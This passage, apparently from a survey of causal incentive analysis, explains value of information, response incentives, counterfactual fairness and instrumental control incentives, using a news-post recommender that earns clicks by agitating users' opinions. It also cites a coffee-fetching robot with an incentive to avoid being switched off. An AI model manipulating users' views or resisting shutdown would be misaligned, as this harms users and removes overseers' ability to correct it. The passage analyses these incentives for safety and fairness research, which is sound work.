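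Some nested counterfactuals avoid the problem. In the recommender model, a calm post never changes anyone's opinion, so calm users would still be calm after seeing one. An experimenter could therefore learn how they would respond to an inflammatory post, with their opinions as they would have been after a calm post, by showing them the inflammatory post while holding their opinions calm. This is a single-world experiment, though holding opinions fixed would be hard in practice.

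Carey lists cross-world queries as a limitation of incentive analysis, because the definitions of response incentives and instrumental control incentives both rely on them. He replies that the graphical tests check whether an incentive can be present, and that they do this without computing any counterfactual. For example, if no directed path runs from the decision to X, then X_d equals X for every user, so the nested counterfactual U_{X_d} equals the actual utility, whatever the functions are and however the unmodelled causes are related.

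The reply works for ruling out incentives, but measuring an incentive's strength still requires the cross-world quantities. Carey considers whether an AI system's own causal model could supply them. A 2024 result by Richens and Everitt suggests that agents which perform well under a wide enough range of changes to their environment must have learned a causal model of it. But the theorem covers only the effects of interventions, and Carey sees less reason to expect an agent to have answers about situations that can't occur. He concludes that measuring these incentives will require either independence assumptions or new definitions that are easier to test.

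Value of information and value of control avoid this difficulty because each is a difference between two expected utilities, and each expected utility is computed in a single world.

### What PyCID computes

*PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes a Python library for building and analysing these diagrams. A user enters a list of arrows and says which nodes are decisions and which are utilities. That is enough for the library to draw the graph and, if the diagram has one decision, to list the nodes that admit each of the four incentives.

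If the user adds the possible decisions and a probability distribution for each remaining node, PyCID can also find an optimal policy and calculate expected utility, with or without an intervention. For the recommender, the input would be the five arrows, the 0.3 chance of arriving agitated, the 0.6 chance of becoming agitated, and the table of click probabilities. PyCID can also calculate how large the value of information and the value of control are. For diagrams with several agents, it finds Nash equilibria, which are sets of policies in which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. It can also generate random diagrams, which researchers use to look for counterexamples to conjectures.

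PyCID doesn't fully implement SCIMs. It lets users write a node's behaviour as a function but converts that function into a table of conditional probabilities. The two versions of the recommender that gave 68% and 50% would therefore become identical inside the library, and PyCID can't compute nested counterfactuals. In 2021, Fox and colleagues listed support for structural causal models as a likely extension, which would allow PyCID to measure response incentives and instrumental control incentives.

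Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pycid* lists no update that adds this support, and the feature list for version 0.8.2 of the Causal Incentives project's *PyCID* doesn't include it either. Another Python library, pyAgrum, does compute counterfactuals, using Pearl's twin network method. This method joins two copies of the model, one for what happened and one for what would have happened, and gives both the same unmodelled causes.

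## Testing what the agent would gain by observing

Suppose the developers of the post recommender consider hiding users' opinions from it. This would reduce clicks if knowing those opinions helps the system choose posts. The value of information measures how much it helps. Sometimes the diagram alone shows that this value is zero. Otherwise, an analyst has to calculate it from the model's numbers.

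### Materiality and value of information

Let 𝒱\*(ℳ) be the highest expected utility that any policy can attain in a model ℳ, so that 𝒱\*(ℳ) = max E_π[𝒰] over all policies π. Everitt and colleagues compare this figure in two versions of the model, one with the information link X → D and one without it. An observation X is material if removing its link lowers the figure:

𝒱\*(ℳ without X → D) < 𝒱\*(ℳ).

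The value of information (VoI) is the size of the gap. It also applies to variables that the agent doesn't observe yet:

VoI(X) = 𝒱\*(ℳ with X → D) − 𝒱\*(ℳ without X → D).

Carey gives the example of a player who scores 1 for calling a fair coin correctly and 0 otherwise. A player who sees the coin first can win every time, and one who doesn't wins half the time, so seeing the coin is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The value of observing is never negative, because an agent can ignore what it sees.

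X can't be a variable that the decision affects. For example, VoI isn't defined for the opinions users hold after reading, because a link from those opinions back to the choice of posts would create a loop.

### The test for a single decision

The graphical test has three steps:

1. Draw the link X → D if the diagram doesn't already have it.
2. Find the utility nodes that are descendants of D.
3. Check whether D and the agent's other observations together d-separate X from those utility nodes.

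If every path is blocked, X is nonrequisite, and its VoI is zero in every model with that graph. If any path stays open, X is requisite, and the graph admits VoI for X.

In Everitt and colleagues' grade prediction example, the predictor sees each applicant's gender and high school. Race influences which high school an applicant attends, the school influences the applicant's education, and education determines the university grade. Gender has no effect on grades in this imagined population. The predictor's utility is the accuracy of its prediction.

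Gender is nonrequisite because its only path to accuracy runs through the prediction. High school is requisite because it connects to accuracy through education. The predictor doesn't see race, so the analyst tests it by adding a link from race to the prediction. The only other path from race to accuracy runs through high school, which the predictor already observes, so race is nonrequisite too. But if the university withheld the high school from the predictor, that path would open and the graph would admit VoI for race. Whether a variable is requisite therefore depends on what else the agent observes.

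This is the only one of the four incentive tests that also works on diagrams whose arrows aren't causal. It compares what the agent can achieve with different information, and the probabilities that result from each policy are enough to make that comparison.

### Why the test is sound and complete

Suppose the test finds that X is nonrequisite. Once we know the decision and the agent's other observations, knowing X doesn't help predict the utilities downstream of the decision. Each decision then has the same expected downstream utility whatever the value of X. The decision can't affect the remaining utilities, so a decision that is best for one value of X is best for all of them. We can therefore take any optimal policy that uses X and feed it one fixed value in place of the real one. The resulting policy ignores X and does equally well.

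Links that can each be removed alone can't always be removed together. If two thermometers always agree, an agent can do without either of them, but not without both. Under the graphical test, both readings are requisite because they come from the actual temperature, which the agent doesn't observe, so each reading stays connected to it. Everitt and colleagues prove that if several observations are each nonrequisite under the test, the agent can safely ignore them all together.

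Completeness is harder to prove, because X can be statistically related to the utility without changing which decision is best. In the recommender model, for instance, agitated users click more than calm users on either post, but if the same post is best for both groups, the system gains nothing by telling them apart.

Nielsen and Jensen attempted a completeness proof in 1999, but Everitt and colleagues point out that it assumes dependence is enough to make an observation useful. They also find a flaw in the criterion itself, which conditions on all of the agent's observations, including X, but not on the decision. Taken literally, this makes every existing observation look useless, because conditioning on a variable d-separates it from everything else. The criterion would therefore miss the value of observing the high school in the grade example.

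Everitt and colleagues prove completeness by constructing, for any graph where X is requisite, a model in which X is material. The construction uses two paths in the graph, a directed path from the decision to a utility and an open path between X and the same utility. If the open path has no colliders, the model is a version of the coin game. The open path carries the result of a coin toss to both X and the utility, which equals 1 if the decision matches the toss. The agent can always win by copying X, but has to guess if it can't see X.

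If the path has a collider, X helps the agent interpret another observation. For example, suppose X and S are independent coin tosses, and the agent observes W, which indicates whether they landed the same way. The agent wins 1 for matching S. Neither W nor X alone gives any information about S, but together they determine it, so observing X is again worth 0.5. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim independently found the same completeness result in 2020, as did Lee and Bareinboim.

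### What the recommender would gain

In the recommender model with numbers, the system observes the user's original opinion O, and the click U is the only utility. Given the post D, the path O → I → U stays open because the system doesn't observe I, the opinion after reading. O is therefore a requisite observation, and the graph admits VoI for it.

In the original version of the model, the best policy shows everyone inflammatory posts and earns 0.632 clicks per user. A system that couldn't see O could follow the same policy, so the VoI of O is 0.632 − 0.632 = 0.

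In the variant, inflammatory posts agitate calm users with probability 0.4 instead of 0.6. The best policy shows these posts only to users who are already agitated and gets 0.59 clicks per user. Without O, the system has to treat everyone alike, and its best option is again to show everyone inflammatory posts. This gets 0.548 clicks per user, so the VoI of O is 0.59 − 0.548 = 0.042.

So the VoI of O is 0 in one population and 0.042 in the other, even though the graph is the same. If we vary the probability of agitating a calm user and keep the other numbers fixed, the VoI of O is 0.06 up to a probability of about 0.36. It then falls steadily to zero at 0.5 and stays there.

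In the variant, hiding O from the system would also be worse for users. A system that sees O leaves calm users calm, so 30% of users are agitated after reading. A system that can't see O shows everyone inflammatory posts, which raises the figure to 58%.

An analyst can also test variables that the system doesn't observe. So far, a user's susceptibility to inflammatory posts has been an unmodelled cause. Suppose the analyst draws it as a node S with an arrow into I and adds a link from S to D. The path S → I → U is open, so the graph admits VoI for susceptibility. The table gives the most clicks per user that the system can attain with each set of information.

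| What the system observes | Original model | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.632 | 0.548 |
| Opinion only | 0.632 | 0.590 |
| Susceptibility only | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Both | 0.716 | 0.674 |

In both versions, a system that already sees opinions would gain 0.084 clicks per user by learning who is susceptible. That is twice what seeing opinions is worth in the variant. A developer who worries about manipulation should therefore be wary of any input from which the system could estimate susceptibility, since the system could then tell whose opinions are worth changing.

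The table also shows that two observations can be worth more together than separately. In the original model, seeing users' opinions is worth nothing to a system that sees neither variable, but 0.024 to one that already sees susceptibility. Such a system gives calm posts to users it can't agitate. Seeing their opinions lets it pick out those who are already agitated and would click more on an inflammatory post.

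In the original model, the agent would gain nothing by observing opinions, but this result depends on the model's numbers rather than its graph. A developer who relied on it would have to recalculate it whenever users' reactions changed. Even a zero that follows from the graph needs rechecking if the system gains a new input.

### Several decisions and what the agent remembers

Many AI systems make a series of decisions, and an early observation may be useful later. In a diagram where one agent makes several decisions, the information links also show what the agent remembers. An agent with perfect recall has a link into each decision from every earlier decision and from everything it observed when making those decisions.

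*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proves a complete criterion under a weaker condition, called solubility or sufficient recall. This condition allows the agent to forget things that are no longer useful for its remaining decisions.

To check this condition, the analyst puts the decisions in some order and gives each one an extra parent representing the rule the agent follows there. The diagram is soluble if there is an order in which each decision, together with its observations, d-separates all earlier rules from the utilities downstream of it. The agent can then work out the best rule for its last decision without knowing the rules it used earlier, and work backwards from there.

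Suppose the recommender serves a user twice and sees the user's current opinion each time. If the first post affects later clicks only by changing that opinion, the diagram is soluble even if the system forgets the first post. But if users get bored with posts they have already seen, the first post also affects later clicks directly, and the diagram is soluble only if it has a link from the first decision to the second.

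For soluble diagrams, the analyst applies the d-separation test to every information link and deletes the nonrequisite ones. Deleting one link can make another nonrequisite, so the analyst repeats the test until none remain. For example, suppose an agent writes a note about a user's opinion at one decision, then reads the note before choosing a post at a later decision. If the agent also observes the opinion directly at the later decision, the note adds no information, and the analyst can delete the link from the note to that decision. The first decision then no longer affects clicks, so the analyst can also delete the link from the user's opinion to the first decision.

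The order of deletion doesn't affect the final graph, called the minimal reduction. Nilsson and Lauritzen showed in 2000 that the deleted links have zero VoI. Van Merwijk and colleagues add the converse, that for any surviving link from a chance node, there is at least one model with the original graph in which that observation has positive VoI.

The theorem doesn't cover links from one decision to another, because the criterion isn't complete for these. Suppose an agent's utility depends only on the combination of two decisions it makes. The criterion doesn't rule out the link from the first decision to the second, but the agent could choose the best pair of decisions in advance, so it doesn't need to observe the first one.

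### Proving completeness for soluble diagrams

The coin game from the single-decision proof can fail when there is a second decision. Suppose the agent can see X at both decisions, and the utility is 1 if the second decision matches X. The agent can then ignore X at the first decision and copy it at the second, so observing X at the first decision doesn't increase its expected utility.

Van Merwijk and colleagues solve this by giving the second decision a task of its own. Their model amounts to a game with two hidden coins, in which X is a random choice of one of them. In the first decision, the agent uncovers one coin. In the second, it sees X and the uncovered coin, then names one of the two coins and says how that coin landed. It gets one point for being right about how the coin landed and another for naming the randomly chosen coin.

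An agent that sees X at the first decision uncovers the right coin and always gets two points. Without seeing X, it uncovers the wrong coin half the time. When that happens, its best choice is to name the coin that X picked and guess how it landed, which earns 1.5 points on average. Its overall average without seeing X at the first decision is 1.75 points, so that observation is worth 0.25 points.

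For larger diagrams, the analysis uses a "tree of systems". A system is the set of paths that makes one observation useful to one decision. It contains a path that carries information about the utility, a path through which the decision affects that utility, and paths from any colliders to the decision. If one of these paths runs through another information link, that link needs its own system to ensure that the agent passes the information on.

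The systems may share nodes, which makes it hard to analyse them separately. Van Merwijk and colleagues therefore copy the shared nodes and remove surplus arrows, without changing the information available to each decision. A map called a homomorphism sends each copy in the new graph to the original node it came from. They build their model on the new graph and then transfer it to the original, where each node holds the values of all its copies. They prove that an observation with positive VoI in the new graph still has positive VoI in the original.

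The researchers apply the criterion to a system that receives a suggested action from a human at each step. The analyst can't delete any link from the suggestions, so the graph admits value of information (VoI) for every suggestion. This supports an informal claim from earlier research that a system can learn about its reward through a human's orders. The researchers also extended PyCID to apply the test to diagrams with more than one decision, where previously it handled only one.

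### Diagrams where the agent forgets something useful

Suppose an agent sees a coin, writes a note, and later has to call the coin using only the note. The diagram has two decisions, writing the note and calling the coin, and it is insoluble because the meaning of the note depends on the rule the agent followed when writing it. This structure appears in Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*. The note is material because reading it lets the agent win every time instead of half the time. Any system that leaves notes for itself and then loses the original information faces a similar problem.

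In 2020, Lee and Bareinboim published a criterion that also covers insoluble diagrams and can identify past decisions that the agent may safely forget. It uses the fact that an optimal policy never needs to randomise, so if we know everything the agent observed at a decision, we can treat the decision itself as known. This handles the case where two decisions jointly determine the utility and the agent observes nothing before the first. The agent's policy already settles the first decision, so the agent doesn't need to observe it when making the second.

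The criterion is sound, but it has not been proven complete. One of its conditions is that the outcome is d-separated from the agent's choice of rules given the decisions in question, the observations the agent would keep, and any decisions these determine. This condition fails in the example with the note, because conditioning on the call opens the path rule for the call → call ← note ← coin → winnings.

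Carey and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary for a wide class of diagrams. They assume that every decision can affect the utility and that every observation passes the ordinary d-separation test. If the condition then fails for every observation, each observation is material in at least one model with that graph. To prevent the agent from recovering X through its other decisions, they make X a string of random bits too long for the agent's other observations to carry.

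Lee and Bareinboim's remaining conditions are harder to handle. In one of Carey and colleagues' examples, a coin toss Z picks one of two hidden bits, and C is a copy of Z that is wrong 1% of the time. At an earlier decision, the agent knows Z and both hidden bits but can pass on only a single bit. At the final decision, it observes Z, C and the bit passed on, then names one of the hidden bits and states its value. It earns 10 if the value is right, and 1 more if the bit it names is the one C indicates.

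With Z, the agent can pass on the bit that Z picks and then name it correctly, for an average reward of 10 + 0.99 = 10.99. Without Z, it does best by relying on C when naming the bit. When C is wrong, the agent has received the value of the other bit, so its statement is right only half the time. The first part of the reward falls to 10 × (1 − 0.01 × 0.5) = 9.95, while the second is always 1. The total is 10.95, so observing Z is worth 0.04. If C were a perfect copy, the agent could use it in place of Z, and observing Z would be worth nothing.

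Adding two more decisions makes this approach fail. In the extended example, these decisions carry the value of C to the utility, and the agent observes both before making the final decision. It can choose them so that they match when Z is 0 and differ when Z is 1, then compare them to recover Z exactly without observing it. The agent attains the maximum of 11 whether or not it observes Z, so the VoI of Z is zero despite the noise in C.

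Z could still be material in some other model with the same graph. To prove Lee and Bareinboim's criterion complete, someone would have to take each observation that the criterion doesn't rule out and construct a model with the same graph in which that observation is material. Carey and colleagues don't know how to do this when the agent can hide information in its other decisions. When their paper appeared in July 2024, nobody had found a complete criterion for insoluble diagrams. An analyst can rely on Lee and Bareinboim's criterion when it rules out materiality, but when it doesn't, the observation may still be useless in every model with that graph.

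## Testing what the agent's decision will depend on, and when that is unfair

The value of information measures what an agent would gain by seeing a variable, but a decision can also depend on variables that the agent never sees. In the five-node version of the recommender, users' original opinions affect the choice of posts only through the system's estimate of those opinions. Changing the opinions before users visit the site could therefore still change which posts the system chooses.

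### Response incentives

Everitt and colleagues call this kind of dependence a response. A policy responds to a variable X if, for some values of the unmodelled causes, forcing X to some value x would change the decision (D_x ≠ D). X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. Designers may welcome a response incentive on a shutdown instruction but object to one on an applicant's race.

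In the original recommender model with numbers, the only optimal policy shows everyone inflammatory posts. Agitating a calm user before the visit wouldn't change the post, so the original opinion O has no response incentive. In the variant, the only optimal policy shows calm posts to calm users and inflammatory posts to agitated ones. Agitating a calm user before the visit would change the post, so O has a response incentive.

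A response incentive is either present or absent, regardless of how much the agent gains by responding. Suppose the probability of agitating a calm user were 0.49. A calm user would then click on a calm post with probability 0.5 and on an inflammatory one with probability 0.494. The optimal policy would treat the two groups differently, although ignoring their opinions would lose only 0.7 × 0.006 = 0.0042 clicks per user. At exactly 0.5, the two posts get equally many clicks from calm users, so one optimal policy shows everyone the same post, and the incentive disappears.

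### The graphical test

The test for a diagram with one decision has three steps:

1. Use d-separation to check which of the agent's observations are requisite.
2. Delete the information links from all the others. With a single decision, one pass is enough to produce the minimal reduction.
3. Look for a directed path from X to the decision in the minimal reduction.

The graph admits a response incentive on X, meaning that at least one model with that graph has the incentive, if and only if there is such a path. In the recommender, O is a requisite observation, so the link O → D remains and the graph admits a response incentive on O.

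*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* applies the test to its example of the lecturer, who wants good test results. The lecturer knows how many graduate students are in the class, and the analyst keeps this link because the number affects attendance and therefore results. The lecturer also knows how reviewers received a recent paper, but the analyst deletes that link because it has no bearing on the results. Student illness would be useful to know about, but the lecturer can't find out about it in advance, so no path leads from illness to the decision. Only the number of graduate students admits a response incentive. A value of information test would also pick out illness, just as it would pick out altitude for a pilot whose altitude sensors are broken beyond repair.

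The test is sound because there is always an optimal policy that uses only requisite observations. If the minimal reduction has no directed path from X to the decision, changing X can't affect anything this policy uses. At least one optimal policy then doesn't respond to X, so X has no response incentive.

To prove completeness, Everitt and colleagues construct a model in which every optimal policy must respond to X. In its simplest form, S is a coin toss with the value +1 or −1, and X is normally 1. The agent observes W = X × S, makes decision D and earns S × D, so it can earn 1 every time by copying W. Forcing X to 0 makes W equal 0 whichever way the coin landed. The decision then carries no information about S, and the average utility falls to 0. An optimal policy whose decisions stayed the same under this intervention would still earn 1, so every optimal policy's decisions must change.

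### The grade predictor and counterfactual fairness

The university's grade predictor sees each applicant's gender and high school, but not their race. Only the high school is a requisite observation, so the minimal reduction keeps the link from high school to the prediction and drops the one from gender. The path race → high school → prediction remains, so the graph admits a response incentive on race but not on gender.

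This result bears on a definition of fairness from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A predictor is counterfactually fair if each person's prediction would have had the same probability distribution had the person's protected attribute been different. In the notation of influence diagrams, a policy is fair with respect to an attribute A if

P(D_{a′} = d | observations, A = a) = P(D = d | observations, A = a)

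for every decision d, every set of observations and every alternative value a′. Editing the attribute in the applicant's record is not enough to test this. As *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) explains with a loan application, gender influences the applicant's other features, so those may have to change too.

Kusner and colleagues also argue for testing individuals instead of averages. A system could discriminate strongly against half of a group and strongly in favour of the other half, and the average effect of the attribute would be zero.

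Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair with respect to a sensitive attribute if it uses only variables that are not descendants of that attribute. Gender and race are both ancestors of the predicted grade, so a predictor could be unfair with respect to either. The objective rewards unfairness when all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair, and Everitt and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when the attribute has a response incentive. At least one of the most accurate predictors is fair with respect to gender, but in some models with this graph, none is fair with respect to race.

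One direction of the proof is immediate, since an optimal policy that never responds to the attribute is fair. For the other direction, suppose some optimal policy is fair but picks at random among several decisions. Because the policy is fair, changing the attribute can't change the set of decisions it might pick. The policy can therefore always take the first decision in that set, using a fixed order. It remains optimal and no longer responds to the attribute.

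Everitt and colleagues suggest withholding the high school from the predictor to remove the response incentive on race. This reverses both conclusions about race.

| What the predictor sees | Value of information for race | Response incentive on race |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and high school | not admitted | admitted |
| Gender only | admitted | not admitted |

When the predictor sees the school, race adds no information about grades, but there is a response incentive on race because race can affect the prediction through the school. Hiding the school removes that incentive, since race has no other route to the prediction, and makes race useful for predicting grades. An analyst who used the value of information as a fairness test would therefore approve the design that shows the school and reject the one that hides it. The value of information still matters when the school is hidden, because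 the predictor would benefit from any new input that revealed race.

### What fairness costs in accuracy

Hiding the school leaves this predictor with only gender, which does not help it predict grades. Its best policy is then to predict the same grade for every applicant, which is fair with respect to race but does not help in choosing whom to admit.

Kusner and colleagues faced the same problem with data on 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They wanted to predict first-year grades from entrance exam scores and earlier grades, but believed that race and sex had biased both. Hiding every descendant of race and sex would have left no inputs, so they tried to extract the part of each student's record that race and sex don't explain. One predictor used an inferred variable called "knowledge". Another used the residuals from predicting the scores from race and sex.

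| Predictor | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|
| All inputs, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Race and sex left out | 0.894 |
| Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |
| Residuals | 0.918 |

The residual method's error was about 5% higher than that of the predictor with all inputs. Both fair predictors are fair only if the assumed causal model is right, and Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that even complete experimental data generally can't test the model's functions.

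A later result gives the smallest possible loss. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, assume that the attribute A is independent of the unmodelled causes U, and that a person's features and attribute together determine U. For an attribute with two values, a and a′, perfect counterfactual fairness then raises the mean squared error by at least

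Var(A) × E_U[(E[Y | U, a] − E[Y | U, a′])²],

where Y is the outcome to predict. For example, take two groups of equal size, so that Var(A) = 0.25, and suppose that belonging to one of them lowers anyone's expected grade by 0.4 points. The loss is 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.04. The best fair predictor averages the prediction for the actual applicant with the one for the same applicant in the other group, weighted by group size. Predictions of 3.0 and 3.4 would both become 3.2.

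This loss also indicates how strongly an accuracy objective rewards unfairness, which the graph can't show. To use the averaging method, developers must estimate what each applicant's features would have been in the other group. Zhou and colleagues show that if these estimates are off by at most ε, and the predictor's output changes by at most L per unit change in its inputs, the average unfairness is at most Lε.

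### Whether race can be a cause

All of these definitions require an intervention on race. Critics doubt that this makes sense, because we should have some idea of how to set any node in a causal diagram, and nobody can set a person's race. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) reviews the dispute. VanderWeele and Robinson argued in 2014 that causal questions should concern factors that people can change, such as education and socioeconomic status. Sen and Wasow described race in 2016 as a "bundle of sticks", a composite of many variables. Researchers who follow Pearl reply that a cause need not be something anyone can physically manipulate.

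Kusner and colleagues side with Pearl. They treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many specific interventions, each of which may be possible even if nobody could carry out all of them together. Experiments that randomise the names on job applications carry out one of these interventions by changing the race that an employer perceives.

Recent papers also disagree about what should change along with race. According to *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025), the usual counterfactual question is how someone would have been treated if their race alone had been different. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) argues that, because protected attributes are social constructs, seemingly neutral features should change with them.

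For the grade predictor, this choice can determine whether the graph admits a response incentive on race. If the race node stands for the race that a reader infers from an applicant's name, it has no arrow to high school, and the graph admits no response incentive on it. If the node stands for a social position that affects where people go to school, the graph has that arrow and admits the incentive. Both diagrams could be accurate, so a finding of "no response incentive on race" is hard to interpret until the analyst says what the node means.

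### How fair labels can lead to unfair predictions

Hiding the sensitive attribute can create unfairness. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. An insurer that sees only the car's colour will charge members of that race more. If the relationships are linear and the insurer also sees race, the best predictor subtracts the effect of race on car colour, leaving aggressiveness. Changing a driver's race would then change both race and car colour, but their effects on the price would cancel out. The graph therefore admits a response incentive on race, although this particular model doesn't have one.

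Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, call unfairness that is absent from the training labels, or smaller there, introduced unfairness. Their main measure compares the gap between two groups' average predictions Ŷ with the gap between their average labels Y:

|E(Ŷ | a₁) − E(Ŷ | a₀)| − |E(Y | a₁) − E(Y | a₀)|.

A positive result means that the model has widened the gap. One cause is the loss function. Suppose 80% of male job applicants have maths degrees and 20% have statistics degrees, with the proportions reversed for women. Mathematicians pass a hiring test 51% of the time and statisticians 49%, so the pass rates of men and women differ by 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012. A model trained on squared error predicts 0.51 and 0.49, which reproduces this gap. A model that must predict pass or fail, with an equal penalty for each mistake, predicts that every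 mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail. The gap between men and women in its predictions is 0.6, so the model has introduced 0.588.

For an unrestricted loss function, a graph admits this kind of incentive exactly when some requisite input is d-connected to the sensitive attribute. The conditions are stricter for losses such as squared error, where the best prediction is the expected label. The predictor must also lack access to the attribute, and the attribute must stay d-connected to the loss given the predictor's inputs, so the graph must admit value of information for the attribute. The graph in the hiring example doesn't, because gender affects the test result only through the degree, which is already an input to the model.

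Another of Ashurst and colleagues' examples does meet the stricter conditions. A model predicts who will pass the final test of a music course, based only on an initial test. Half of the men and half of the women have high aptitude. Regardless of gender, 95% of people with high aptitude and 5% of those with low aptitude pass the final test, so the labels are fair. But the initial test is biased, because all high-aptitude men pass it, compared with 90% of high-aptitude women. Among low-aptitude people, 5% of each gender pass it. The table shows the best predictions under squared error, recalculated from these probabilities.

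| | Model sees the initial test only | Model also sees gender |
|---|---|---|
| Man who passed the initial test | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| Woman who passed | 0.905 | 0.903 |
| Man who failed | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| Woman who failed | 0.095 | 0.136 |
| Average for men | 0.520 | 0.500 |
| Average for women | 0.480 | 0.500 |

Without gender as an input, the model can't account for the fact that a failed test means less for a woman than for a man, and it introduces a gap of 0.04. Adding gender closes the gap, and Ashurst and colleagues prove that this always works for losses of this type. It doesn't help here if the model has to predict pass or fail, since gender wouldn't change any of those predictions.

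Closing the gap between groups doesn't make the model counterfactually fair. A high-aptitude woman who failed the initial test gets a prediction of 0.136. If she had been a man, she would have passed it and received 0.907. Women who passed the initial test also do slightly worse when the model has gender as an input, which Ashurst and colleagues note may seem unfair to them.

The graphical conditions are easy to meet, and many models that meet them introduce little or no unfairness. Ashurst and colleagues generated 1,000 random six-variable models for each set of conditions. The gap grew by more than 0.01 in 20% of the models with all-or-nothing loss, and in 16% of those with losses such as squared error.

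### Proxies, including those the graph omits

An input that seems a reasonable basis for a decision can become a proxy for a sensitive attribute during training. In another example from Ashurst and colleagues, human reviewers give 5 points for either a maths or a statistics degree, then add a point for men and subtract one for women. Men hold 80% of the maths degrees and women 80% of the statistics degrees. A model given only the degree learns to score mathematicians 5.6 and statisticians 4.4. The overall gap between men and women shrinks from 2 points to 0.72, so by the main measure the model introduces no unfairness. But the remaining gap comes entirely from the degree, even though the reviewers valued both degrees equally. An auditor who had approved the degree as a fair criterion would miss this, so Ashurst and colleagues also compare effects along individual causal paths.

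The response incentive test can miss a proxy because it follows only directed paths from the attribute. Suppose the race of an applicant's parents influences both the applicant's race and the neighbourhood where the family lives, and the predictor uses the neighbourhood as an input. No directed path leads from the applicant's race to the neighbourhood, so the test shows no response incentive on the applicant's race, even if the predictor predicts lower grades for one group. Kusner and colleagues would treat the parents' race as a protected attribute too. The conditions for introduced unfairness cover this case without that addition, because any d-connection counts.

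No graphical test can find a proxy if the diagram omits its connection to the attribute. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) argues that starting from protected attributes generally carries this risk, because no individual's features capture the social conditions that people live in, and calls for modelling those conditions explicitly. For the grade predictor, that could mean adding a node for how the region funds its schools. Developers can also check the diagram against data. With the high school hidden, the graph implies that the predictor's inputs are independent of race, so if those inputs predict race, the graph is missing an arrow or a common cause.

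## Testing what the agent would gain by controlling

The value of information and response incentives both concern influences on the decision, whereas manipulation concerns the decision's influence on everything else. For the post recommender, the question is whether it gains clicks by changing what users think. The oldest concept for such questions is the value of control, which Ross Shachter defined in 1986.

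### Value of control

Imagine that the agent could choose how some variable X gets its value, in addition to making its usual decision. The value of control (VoC) of X is the amount by which this would raise the best expected utility the agent can attain:

VoC(X) = max E_π[𝒰_g] − max E_π[𝒰].

The first maximum is over all policies π and all functions g, with the same inputs, that could replace the existing function for X. The second is over policies alone. VoC is never negative, because the agent could leave the function unchanged.

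Shachter already knew that X can have value of control (VoC) only if a directed path leads from X to a utility. Everitt and colleagues prove that the graph admits positive VoC for X if and only if such a path remains in the minimal reduction, the graph left after removing information links from nonrequisite observations. If no such path remains, X can affect the utility only through observations that an optimal policy can ignore, so changing X's function can't raise the best attainable utility.

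Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, illustrate this with Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to water his lawn. He has read the weather forecast and knows whether the newspaper has arrived. He would gain by controlling the weather, because it affects the grass. He would also gain by controlling the forecast, because he could make it more accurate. A directed path leads from the newspaper through his decision to the grass. But knowing whether the newspaper has arrived doesn't help him decide whether to water, so the analyst deletes the link from the newspaper to the decision, which removes the path.

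The recommender's estimate of users' opinions resembles the forecast. If the system observed only a pure-noise estimate in the variant of the model where inflammatory posts agitate fewer calm users, making the estimate copy the users' original opinions would gain it 0.042 clicks per user. Observing those opinions directly would gain it the same amount.

Controlling the opinions themselves is worth more. The highest click rate in the model is 0.8, which the system gets by showing inflammatory posts to agitated users. If it could make every user agitated, its click rate would rise from the original model's 0.632 to 0.8. It makes no difference whether users become agitated before or after they read, so VoC is 0.168 for both the original opinion O and the influenced opinion I.

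### Why value of control isn't enough

The recommender cannot change what users thought before they arrived, so a VoC of 0.168 for O is a poor guide to what the system will do.

The 2019 version of the theory called positive value of control an "intervention incentive". Carey and colleagues objected that the term overstates the incentives that shape an agent's policy. Under this definition, a chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it could do nothing to cause it.

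The replacement is the instrumental control incentive (ICI), which takes into account what the agent's decision can affect. It uses the nested counterfactual 𝒰_{X_d}, the utility under the actual decision but with X as it would have been under an alternative decision d. Let **pa** be the values that the agent observes. There is an ICI on X in that context if, for every optimal policy π\*, some alternative d gives

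E_π\*[𝒰_{X_d} | **pa**] ≠ E_π\*[𝒰 | **pa**].

Everitt and colleagues explain the formula by giving the agent two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other has all the remaining effects. X has an ICI if changing the first copy alone would change the agent's expected utility.

A graph admits an ICI on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node, which may be X itself. The analyst doesn't need to compute the minimal reduction, because in an acyclic diagram with one decision, no path from the decision can return to it through an information link.

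Without such a path, replacing X by X_d does not change the utility. To prove that the criterion is complete, Everitt and colleagues take any graph with such a path and build a model in which each variable along the path copies the one before it. The decision is 0 or 1, and the utility equals the decision. The only optimal policy chooses 1, and replacing X by its value under decision 0 reduces the utility from 1 to 0.

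Instrumental control incentives (ICIs) are named after instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as means to something else. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. It must get beans, operate the espresso machine and avoid being switched off before it finishes. Each of these lies on a path from the robot's decision to the coffee, so the graph admits an ICI on all of them, including whether the robot stays switched on.

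### The recommender's incentive to change opinions

In the original recommender model, the optimal policy shows inflammatory posts to everyone, and users who arrive calm click with probability 0.56. A calm post would have left these users calm. If we keep the inflammatory post but replace the influenced opinion with the one a calm post would have produced, the click probability drops to 0.2. Influenced opinions therefore have an ICI when the user arrives calm. They have none when the user arrives agitated, because such users stay agitated whatever they read.

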